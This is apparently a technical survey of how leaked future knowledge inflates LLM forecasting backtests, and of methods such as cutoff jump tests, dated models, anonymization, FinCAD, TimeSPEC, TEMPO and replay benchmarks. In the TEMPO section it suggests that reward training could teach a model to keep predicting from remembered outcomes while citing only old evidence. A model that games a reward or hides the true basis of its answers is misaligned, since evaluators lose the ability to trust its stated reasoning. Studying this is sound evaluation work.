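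If a suitable control exists, the evaluator can add B to the measured loss and report a corrected score. A jump at the cutoff doesn't normally justify such a correction, so the evaluator should report the jump separately. The leakage rate that Zhang, Chen and Stadie calculate from a model's written reasoning can't be used as a correction either, because it is a share of the reasoning's influence, not an amount of Brier score.

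### A test with planted leaks

To test the methods, Zhang and Stadie created a case where they knew the answer. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Into this text they mixed news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's had the same topics and lengths but left the outcomes out. Both copies therefore gained recent knowledge, but only the first was exposed to leaked outcomes.

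The experiment used 988 questions that the original model didn't already answer correctly with confidence. For each question, the researchers randomly chose to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of the documents. Inflation was the difference in Brier score between the two trained models. It was about zero for questions with no documents, about 0.01 with one copy, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. The number of copies matters in ordinary training too. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with known amounts of test material, and found that 16 copies of a test item raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

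The experiment partly confirmed the formula b0 × w(2 − w). When Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions by the clean copy's error, inflation at the highest dose rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. But the formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, because the model used the leaked outcomes less there (w was 0.16 in the hardest fifth, compared with about 0.5 on the easier questions).

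Sorting by the clean copy's error uses the outcome, which an evaluator wouldn't want to rely on when deciding where to look. Zhang and Stadie therefore also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand:

| Crowd's uncertainty beforehand | Predicted inflation | Observed inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.054 | 0.068 |
| Middle third | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Highest third | 0.127 | 0.053 |

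They say this version preserves their conclusion, but the observed inflation didn't rise with uncertainty. In this experiment, leakage helped most when the outcome was a surprise, yet an evaluator couldn't have found the affected questions by picking those that had looked hardest to predict.

The jump method detected the planted leak at the right date. Within 90 days of the pretend cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the model with leaked outcomes and 0.012 for an otherwise identical model without them. At 120 days before that cutoff, where there should have been no jump, the estimate was −0.014.

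However, the true inflation averaged 0.024 per question, less than half of the measured jump. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to favor "no" on every question. This hurt its forecasts only a little before the pretend cutoff, when about 18% of questions resolved "yes", but more afterward, when 36% did, which made the jump larger. Real training data are more varied and would probably cause a smaller shift toward one answer. Still, a jump includes all the effects of later information on forecasts near the cutoff, including any harm to forecasts after it.

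### Results for commercial and open models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to models whose leakage was unknown. For the jump method, they compared each model with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have later cutoffs and so shouldn't show a jump at the dates in question. For the other method, they used GPT-5 as the clean control and split the questions at July 2025. The last column gives the smallest effect that each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

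| Method | Model | Estimated leakage | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Clean control | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

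None of the estimates was significantly above zero, but real leakage could have gone unnoticed if it caused a jump as small as the one in the planted experiment. That jump was 0.052, which is below all four limits for the jump method and less than half the limit for Kimi K2.6.

The tests with a clean control could also miss leakage in Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M3. Qwen3.5's training data run into 2026 and MiniMax-M3's to January 2026, so both training periods include July 2025. If leakage helped these models equally before and after that date, the comparison would not detect it. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5's performance changed too much over time to be an ideal control for them.

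A more sensitive test did find a jump for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts can't contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts by two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, on the same questions. GPT-5.5's score relative to those forecasts was 0.078 better in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

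The jump remained when they changed the period to 60 days (0.087) or 120 days (0.061). They then noticed that the forecasts before and after the cutoff had different lead times. When they used only archived forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead, the jump was 0.108. The earlier result of 0.034 for GPT-5.5 may have been lower because the two comparison models could have memorized some of the same outcomes.

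Other checks make the size of the effect less certain. The main estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, compared with 339 after it. The same method found a significant jump of 0.030 at April 1, 2026, when no cutoff occurred, and false jumps in related tests reached 0.048, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. GPT-5.5's jump is larger than any of the false ones, which makes some leakage near its cutoff the most likely explanation. But subtracting 0.078 from all of its backtest scores would be a mistake, because the figure applies only to questions near the cutoff and may partly reflect something that made later forecasts worse.

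Zhang and Stadie also tried the jump method on LiveCodeBench, where other researchers had already documented contamination. It is a set of 1,055 programming problems, each dated by the contest in which it appeared. GPT-4o's success rate had a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its own October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had a jump of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested. The result for Claude became borderline after they adjusted for the problems' difficulty.

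GPT-4o's jump couldn't be converted into a corrected score. The correction for one version of the model ranged from −0.105 to 0.172, depending on the curve used to estimate performance without leakage. Four newer models showed no clear jump of the expected kind. GPT-5's estimated jump was −11.9 points because the control models had improved much more than GPT-5 on later problems, which violated the method's main assumption.

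### Exposure without a drop

Even if a model has seen the sources of earlier test questions, it may do no worse on later ones. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions from mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. It then compared eight models' accuracy on questions from papers published before and after each model's cutoff. On average, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from the later papers.

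Fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of such papers mostly showed the opposite pattern. In one set, three models' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cutoff. In another, which used papers from the main experiment, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points, so the contrast isn't always large.

Rewording existing questions also changed the result. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a model reword LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the solutions the same, and the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. Rewording multiple-choice questions about events on Wikipedia had a weaker effect, shrinking GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

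To confirm that a model's score may not drop even if it has trained on the source papers, one experiment used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and 40 papers known to be in that data. The experiment estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. OLMo 2 had trained on all 40 papers, but its answers to the second kind of question depended on them much less.

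In Zhang and Stadie's terms, rewriting lowers w. The model has seen the material but gets less help from it, so the inflation may be smaller. The scores alone can't confirm this, because later questions may have been easier. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, and they don't claim that the lack of a drop rules out contamination.

These findings are less reassuring for forecasting than for mathematics, because a model that remembers who won an election can answer a question about the result however it is worded. Remembering a paper's abstract is little help in solving a problem with several steps.

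*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) treats a flat result with similar caution. GPT-4.1 scored 0.744 in earlier periods and 0.728 in later ones on a measure of whether the right answer was among its top five. The difference could easily be chance. The paper still does not claim that its benchmark is free of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of the topics.

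### What other before-and-after studies can show

Many studies have inferred leakage from a drop in scores after the training cutoff, but at least part of that drop could occur because models know less about recent events. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which builds test questions from facts that have recently changed, attributes falling scores after the cutoff to contamination in the earlier questions. All the questions had the same format, so a change in format can't explain the fall, but a change in the model's legitimate knowledge could. Some models' scores also began to fall before their cutoffs, probably because their training data contained little about the latest events.

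The gap between older and newer questions in the simulated-ignorance experiment is open to the same objection. But the experiment also compares two models on the same questions, which is closer to a clean control.

Two studies of trading compared periods in which the market had performed similarly. One of them, *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 knowledge cutoff. The market rose by about 13.8% in the middle half of 2021 and 13.4% in the second half of 2024, but the systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. A weaker overall market therefore doesn't explain the drop, but the systems may also have done worse because GPT-4o's knowledge of the companies was about a year old by late 2024.

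The paper's other experiments don't depend on comparing periods. One altered the news, prices and financial figures for 2022 and early 2023, and the systems kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. Recency can't explain that, but a system that always favored well-known technology companies would also have kept most of its predictions. In a quiz about past prices and market events, three models scored between 85% and 93% depending on the type of question. This shows that they knew the outcomes, but not that they used them when trading. Fine-tuning two small models on past market data raised their accuracy on familiar data from a little over 50% to more than 70% and lowered it on new data. This is direct evidence that training on outcomes can inflate a backtest, but it doesn't show how much of the original systems' 50% to 72% fall was due to leakage.

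Benhenda (2026) controlled for recency more directly in *Look-Ahead-Bench*. He had models trade five large technology stocks and measured their returns relative to holding the shares. Between the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024, the relative return fell by 15 to 22 percentage points for two Llama models and DeepSeek 3.2, but rose by 0.3 to 1.3 points for three commercial models designed to know nothing after January 2020.

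Those three models couldn't have memorized either period, but they may be weak controls. Their knowledge was already more than a year old in the first period, so they had less of an advantage from recent knowledge to lose in the second. With so few stocks, luck could also have a large effect on the results. A strategy that traded at random fell by 10.3 points between the same two periods, and one that bought recent losers fell by 10.8.

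In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan avoid much of the problem by comparing cases from before the cutoff with one another. They gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the company's shares had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They used the combined probability of "up" and "down" to measure how strongly the model seemed to remember the day. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of more than 99.9%.

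The model then forecast share prices from 91,357 news headlines published between 2012 and 2023. Each step up in its rating of a headline predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. The link was stronger for days the model seemed to remember. When the memory measure rose by one standard deviation, the effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third.

A general advantage on events near the cutoff can't easily produce this pattern. However, the model is most likely to remember the price movements of companies that the press covers heavily, and it may also have more legitimate knowledge about those companies. The researchers found no such link in headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, which is what they would expect if memory were the cause. But the model answered "unknown" with near certainty for all of those days, so the memory measure barely varied and the test had little chance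 of finding a link.

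## Can a model be built or altered so that it does not use the future?

Correcting a backtest score for leakage takes a reliable cutoff date or a good control model, and evaluators often have neither. Researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from using later knowledge. Some train new models only on text from before a fixed date. Others hide names and dates that a model could link to what happened, or change how an existing model produces its answers.

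### Training only on old text

A model whose training data never mentions an event contains no information about it to suppress. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, by Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, describes models trained only on text from before a cutoff date as secure but computationally demanding. It also finds a further weakness in instructing an ordinary model to ignore certain years. GPT-4.1 put ten shuffled US presidents in the right order only 36% of the time, so it may not reliably identify which facts came first.

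Several groups have built series of models in which each model's training data stops at a different date, mostly for forecasting research. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The StoriesLM models, trained on old newspapers, have cutoffs between 1900 and 1963.

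In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They selected pages by the date a web archive copied them. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything written in 2016. The models have 1.3 billion parameters, and each round of training took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

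Other models have training data that ends about a century ago. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, while the Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English texts from 1700 to 1913.

A model trained on old text can continue a passage but isn't good at answering questions. Developers usually teach that skill by fine-tuning on sample questions and answers, but modern people or models write these samples and can bring in later knowledge. DatedGPT and TypewriterLM therefore built their sample answers from old documents, keeping an answer only if every word came from the source document or from a short list of words such as "the" and "and". This rule doesn't cover the choice of documents. DatedGPT used a modern model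 to rate which documents were good enough to use, and that model could in principle have favored subjects that later became important.

### Checking for stray later text

Old books pick up newer text when libraries catalog and scan them. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their collection, then checked the trained model for signs of later knowledge. Their first check measures how surprising the model finds a description of an event:

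Bits per byte = total surprise ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The total surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text. If a 50-byte sentence has a total surprise of 69.3, the result is 69.3 ÷ (0.693 × 50) = 2 bits per byte. Since a byte is roughly one English character, the model gave each character a probability of about one in four on average. Dividing by bytes lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently.

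Luo and colleagues applied the formula to 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and was higher overall for later events. For Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary modern model, surprise stayed roughly flat.

The average could rise even if there were a few leaks, so they also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. Under the looser of two scoring rules, which didn't require the right year, Talkie-1930 could explain 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The figures for one version of TypewriterLM were 20.3% and 0.6%. TypewriterLM's low figure for later events is only partial evidence against leaks, because the model also failed to explain most events from before its cutoff. It may have been trained on text about other later events that it couldn't explain when asked.

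Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The library's records can date a serial by the year it began, so volumes printed decades later passed the date filter. Talkie-1930 has leaks too, and correctly identified who was US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff.

Kocur's audit of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918 illustrates how much work a reliable cutoff requires. Kocur searched for words such as "gestapo" and for later years in dates. Some matches were false alarms, such as an encyclopedia in which scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989, and a loan from 1908 that ran until 1968. Real leaks sometimes contained no suspicious words. After training the models, Kocur found translations that a library had filed under the original work's period, including 11 volumes of Proust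 translated in the late 1930s. Later text from that library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection.

Even so, the largest of Kocur's models, with 349 million parameters, clearly reflects its period. Its loss is about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words from the period, a gap that modern Polish models don't show. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the model rates the later words about 8.6 times less likely per byte. Training cost about $104, so a single researcher could afford to build a small dated model.

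### Can a dated model stand in for a modern one?

Yan and colleagues used DatedGPT to estimate how much look-ahead improves stock prediction. Their models rated news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, and they compared the 61,290 ratings with the next day's returns. In the clean test, each headline went to the model whose training data ended the year before. In the other, the model with data through 2024 rated every headline, so its training data could include what happened after most of them.

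When the rating rose by one standard deviation, the next day's return was 0.283 percentage points higher in the clean test and 0.330 points higher with the 2024 model. The Sharpe ratio of a simulated trading strategy, which compares its average return with how much the return varies, was 3.20 in the clean test and 3.65 with the 2024 model.

Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, the rise in returns associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two models' ratings. This figure comes from a separate calculation and is not an addition to the 0.283. The premium may not be entirely due to look-ahead. Two separately trained models make different mistakes, so a second rating would normally improve a prediction even if neither model had seen the outcome. The 2024 model also scored slightly higher than the earliest one on general benchmarks.

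The main objection to dated models is that they are too weak to represent the systems evaluators want to test. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, the 2024 version of DatedGPT answered 23.7% of questions correctly, no better than guessing. A clean backtest of such a model gives almost no evidence of how well GPT-6 would have forecast the same events. Yan and colleagues see their models as a tool for studying look-ahead bias, not as a replacement for leading models. Dated models can also serve as clean controls, though usually weak ones.

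Dated models for historical periods are hard to make larger because there is so little text. TypewriterLM's collection contains 54 billion tokens, and its developers trained on it about 2.6 times over. More text is available for recent cutoffs, but a developer would still need to train a separate large model for each as-of date.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares historical and modern models on 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. One question asks what an Indian nationalist historian might have written in 1922 about Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The paper uses two tests. The likelihood test checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In the free-answer test, the model writes its own answer and another model, Claude, compares it with the authentic text.

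| Test and model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: Talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood: Talkie model of the same size trained on web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Free answers: Talkie-1930, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free answers: GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

A model scores well on the likelihood test when its probabilities match how people wrote at the time. Modern models do poorly partly because they can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to the authentic one. In the free-answer test, a model must follow the instructions and produce one suitable answer, which is much easier for a large model with extensive training in reasoning.

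Underwood and colleagues think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from improving how models reason about the past, without restricting their training data. That could work for a chatbot that students question about Victorian life. A backtest is more demanding, because a model can imitate the style and opinions of 1922 perfectly and still use information from 1923 in its forecast. Only 62 of the benchmark's questions test whether a model declines to answer when the information wasn't yet available.

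### Hiding names and dates

Anonymization is much cheaper than training a new model. The evaluator removes details such as the company's name from the prompt, so that the model can't connect the case with an outcome in its training data.

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company names and products in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, judged whether each headline was good or bad for the company's shares, and a simulated strategy bought the shares or bet against them accordingly for a day. The table gives the average daily return in hundredths of a percentage point.

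| Headlines | Period | Original | Company hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Hiding the company's identity raised GPT-3.5's returns in the earlier period, though only the Thomson Reuters result was clearly more than chance. Returns should have fallen if the model had mainly been remembering the next day's price. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its reading of the headline, which they call the distraction effect.

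Some of that knowledge probably came from later events. When Pfizer agreed to buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified the news as bad for Allergan's shares. With Allergan's name hidden, it classified the same news as good. The shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. Training data about the collapse may have influenced the first answer, making the one-day forecast worse. Later knowledge can therefore lower a backtest score as well as raise it.

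Sarkar and Vafa found that a model can often identify a company whose name is hidden. One of the altered headlines still begins with "'Halo Infinite' delayed", which points to Microsoft, which owns that video game series. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the problem using transcripts of companies' calls with investors. After standard software replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini could still identify 66.9% of the companies. A more thorough method, in which a language model masks the text and rewrites it if another model can still recognize it, reduced this to 9.0%.

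Thorough masking also removes information that the model should have. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 job cuts. That could be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but the anonymized sentence is the same for both.

To keep the model's memory from affecting the measured loss of accuracy, the test used 2,488 calls from after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff. The model estimated how likely each company was to have its credit rating lowered within a year. When it read the original text, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate was associated with a chance of a downgrade that was 6.1 percentage points higher. The difference was 4.7 points with simple masking and 4.9 with the thorough method. Restoring names or numbers recovered more of the lost accuracy than restoring places.

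Wu and colleagues then had the model quote the passage it based each risk rating on. About 41% of the loss came from the model citing different evidence after anonymization. The other 59% came from the model judging the same passage differently.

A lower score after anonymization is therefore weak evidence that the original score depended on leakage. In this case the model couldn't have learned the outcomes in training, yet hiding the names still made its estimates worse. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing original and anonymized versions of texts written after the training cutoff, which would show how large a drop to expect from lost information alone.

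### Subtracting the model's memory

Three recent systems leave the prompt's facts intact and change how an existing model uses its knowledge. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed FinCAD, which tries to subtract the influence of memory as the model writes. TimeSPEC, from Zhang and colleagues, checks the dates of the claims in a model's reasoning. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, retrain the model so that it stops citing later facts. They differ in what they require and in how their developers measured success:

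| System | What it requires | Main evidence that it reduces leakage |
|---|---|---|
| FinCAD | The model's internal scores for each possible next token | Trading returns and rankings of models |
| TimeSPEC | Web search and several extra steps per forecast | Fewer later facts in the written reasoning |
| TEMPO | Downloadable weights and past cases with dates and outcomes | Fewer later facts in the written evidence |

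At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. FinCAD calculates these scores twice. One prompt contains the financial data for the decision, and the other leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what happened. FinCAD then combines the two:

Adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

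Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1 when the model has the data. If these are the only options, the model chooses "buy" with 73% probability. From memory alone, "buy" scores 3 and "sell" scores 0. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the probability of "buy" falls to 50%.

FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date. It first prompts the model about the company on twelve past dates. Equal confidence on all of them may only reflect a generally favorable assessment of the company, so α stays low. If the model's confidence varies and is unusually high for the date being tested, FinCAD treats this as a sign of memorization and raises α. However, a consistently favorable assessment of Nvidia may itself come from training text about the company's later success. In a backtest set in 2010, that would also be hindsight, and FinCAD is designed not to correct it.

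The developers simulated trading in five large companies. FinCAD cut the final value of the portfolios managed by Qwen2.5-14B by an average of 45% for 2010–2020, but changed it by less than 2% for 2025, after the model's cutoff. This is the expected pattern if FinCAD removes memory. But even without FinCAD, the model earned less than an investor who simply held the shares, for all five companies. With Nvidia, it turned $100,000 into $1.09 million, while holding the shares would have produced $1.38 million. FinCAD reduced the model's result to $237,000. The lower return could mean that the correction made the model trade badly.

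Li and colleagues' comparison of models is more informative. They ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios for 2010–2020 and again for 2025, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over every possible group of seven models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

| Method | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.779 |
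| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Anonymization | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later events | 0.482 |

This test is based on the models' decisions, so it can detect an influence that never appears in their explanations. The evidence is limited, since it covers only one later year and the improvement disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is excluded.

Like perplexity tests, FinCAD often can't be used on closed models, and Li and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The subtraction can also damage other abilities. With a fixed α, one model's score on a school mathematics test fell by 21.3 percentage points.

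### Checking each claim against dated sources

TimeSPEC works with any model that can write out its reasons. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast. A checker splits the reasoning into separate claims and sorts them into nine types. Some types, such as timeless facts, pass automatically, and some fail automatically. For the rest, the checker searches for the date each claim became public. If any claim is too late, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which is checked the same way. The final forecast uses only the question and the approved claims.

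Zhang and colleagues judged TimeSPEC by their influence-weighted leakage rate for written reasoning. For Qwen3.5-35B, adding a date-filtered search to the basic date instruction raised the rate from 5.2% to 13.1%, and TimeSPEC lowered it to 1.8%. The search alone improved the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.146. With TimeSPEC the score was 0.161, so most of the improvement remained.

TimeSPEC reduced the leakage rate from 16.7–18.5% to 2.7–4.2% on questions from after the models' cutoffs, where any real leak had to come from the search. It was therefore effective against leaks from search results, though it didn't catch them all.

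The effect on performance depended on the task. The table compares TimeSPEC with a simple date instruction on Qwen3.5-35B. Performance is scored from 0 to 1, but each of the three tasks uses a different formula, so scores can't be compared across tasks.

| Task | Leakage rate | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank five companies' share returns from December 2019 to June 2020 | 26.0% → 12.2% | 0.704 → 0.613 |
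| Predict a basketball player's new salary | 58.5% → 12.8% | 0.635 → 0.695 |
| Predict a US Supreme Court ruling | 11.7% → 5.9% | 0.815 → 0.818 |

Zhang and colleagues go too far when they describe the lower score for shares, 0.613, as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. On their scale, 0.5 means the ranking is unrelated to the returns, so 0.613 still represents some success at ranking shares during a crash that they say nobody could have foreseen. About 12% of the reasoning's influence also still came from later facts.

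Using approved claims doesn't erase the outcome from the weights of the model that makes the final forecast, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it. The date check also wouldn't catch what Ye calls temporal policy contamination, in which a model's memory of the outcome biases which older documents it chooses.

### Rewarding a model for avoiding later facts

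TEMPO uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer has to list its evidence with dates. If any answer in a group cites a fact from after the as-of date, the whole group is scored only on leakage:

Reward = e^(−0.5 × number of later facts)

An answer with no later facts gets 1, an answer with one gets 0.61, and an answer with two gets 0.37. The reward also depends on the quality of the prediction and on how well the reasoning uses the evidence, but only when no answer in the group contains later facts.

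This strict order prevents the model from trading a little leakage for a better prediction. It also shifts training toward prediction without a fixed schedule, because more groups are scored for prediction as leaks become rarer. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a later fact, all eight answers in a group are free of later facts only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

Zhang and Stadie trained two Qwen models on tasks similar to those used for TimeSPEC. Leakage here is the simple share of written claims that come from after the as-of date. The last column gives the untrained model's performance on different cases from after February 2026, whose outcomes it couldn't have learned.

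| Task | Model | Leakage | Performance | Untrained model, unseen outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rankings | Qwen3-30B | 5.4% → 2.5% | 0.584 → 0.625 | 0.476 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7% → 2.4% | 0.690 → 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Salaries | Qwen3-30B | 8.1% → 3.7% | 0.607 → 0.658 | 0.454 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | 11.9% → 1.7% | 0.558 → 0.631 | 0.549 |
| Court rulings | Qwen3-30B | 2.2% → 0.7% | 0.757 → 0.804 | 0.707 |
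| | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.1% → 0.6% | 0.675 → 0.741 | 0.647 |

Leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%, and performance rose in five of the six cases. TimeSPEC had less leakage than TEMPO in five of the six, but TEMPO needs no search or checking once the model is trained. Training took about six hours for each model and task.

The performance scores are less impressive than they look. For court rulings, performance is 1 minus the Brier score, so always answering 50% would score 0.75. Qwen3.5-35B still scored below that after training.

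Zhang and Stadie argue that the trained models must be predicting from legitimate evidence, because they do better than the untrained models did on unseen outcomes. But this compares different models on different cases. The untrained models ranked shares no better than chance when the outcomes were unseen. The trained models scored about 0.63 on shares from the start of the pandemic, a period that both sets of models' pretraining data probably covered. Training may have improved their reasoning from old evidence, or they may have kept using what they remembered without writing it down.

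TEMPO's reward could even encourage the trained models to predict from remembered outcomes, because those predictions score well as long as the written evidence is old. Zhang and Stadie's proof that leakage declines doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the later facts that appear in the written answer. Running the trained models on the cases from after February 2026 would test this directly. If they had learned to predict from legitimate evidence, at least part of their improvement should carry over to outcomes they couldn't remember.

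## How do benchmarks replay the past, and what have they shown?

A replay benchmark is a backtest that other researchers can reuse. It packages past questions with documents from the time, so anyone can test a new agent and get a score within hours. The questions must resolve after the models' training cutoffs. The agent searches a frozen corpus, which is a stored collection of dated documents, instead of the live web.

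### Building a replay

FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting agents, has built three editions of one such benchmark. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, and *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second.

The second edition has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by December, so models whose training data end before October can't have learned the answers. One question was whether ASUU, a union of Nigerian university staff, would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between October 15 and December 31.

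For each question, the company saved an average of about 10,100 web pages, which an agent can search and read much as it would online. The search tool sends the agent's query to Google through a commercial service, then discards every result that has no stored copy. The remaining results keep Google's current ranking, which can give clues about what later became important.

After its research, the agent gives a probability. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of the strike at 72%. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on October 13, and its president had said the next phase "will be total". But the union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December. The agent's Brier score was 0.72² = 0.52.

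FutureSearch's own forecaster, which combines several agent runs, gave 30% and scored 0.09. It took into account progress in the negotiations and the union's habit of giving the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. At the press conference that the Opus agent relied on, the president had also said that the union would meet again before deciding on an indefinite strike. The Opus agent had enough information to give a lower probability, so its 72% looks like a mistake and not just bad luck.

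Most of the agent's bad scores couldn't be traced to such a mistake. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done worst, either outright or compared with FutureSearch's forecaster. The experts found significant errors of reasoning in 24. The researchers included the comparison to guard against hindsight bias, since the other forecaster had done better without knowing the outcome. This is only a partial safeguard, because the outcome still determined which forecast counted as better. If the union had declared the strike, the 72% forecast would have looked better.

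### How the main designs differ

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions against an archive of Reddit posts. Later edits and deletions on Reddit don't affect the archive, and every search tool checks each post's timestamp against the as-of date.

The researchers chose their questions less carefully. They had a language model search the archive and rate how strongly the posts supported the winning side, then kept only markets with strong support. Wang and colleagues object that this favors questions the archive already answers. A market was unlikely to be included if most of Reddit expected the wrong result.

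Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, let simulated time pass. An agent starts with 7.12 million news articles and receives another 244,000 over 88 days. Each day it can search, revise its forecasts and see which questions have resolved. It works in a closed environment without web access and can't open articles dated later than the simulated day. The questions are open-ended, so the agent has to think of the possible answers itself and give each a probability. The score is:

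Brier skill score = 1 − sum of (probability − outcome)² over all the answers

An agent that gives the right answer a 60% probability and a wrong one 30% scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.75. If both answers are wrong, it scores 1 − (1 + 0.36 + 0.09) = −0.45, because the right answer, which it didn't list, counts as 0%. An agent that gives no answer scores 0.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast as well as its accuracy. Its software hides any article dated on or after the simulated day.

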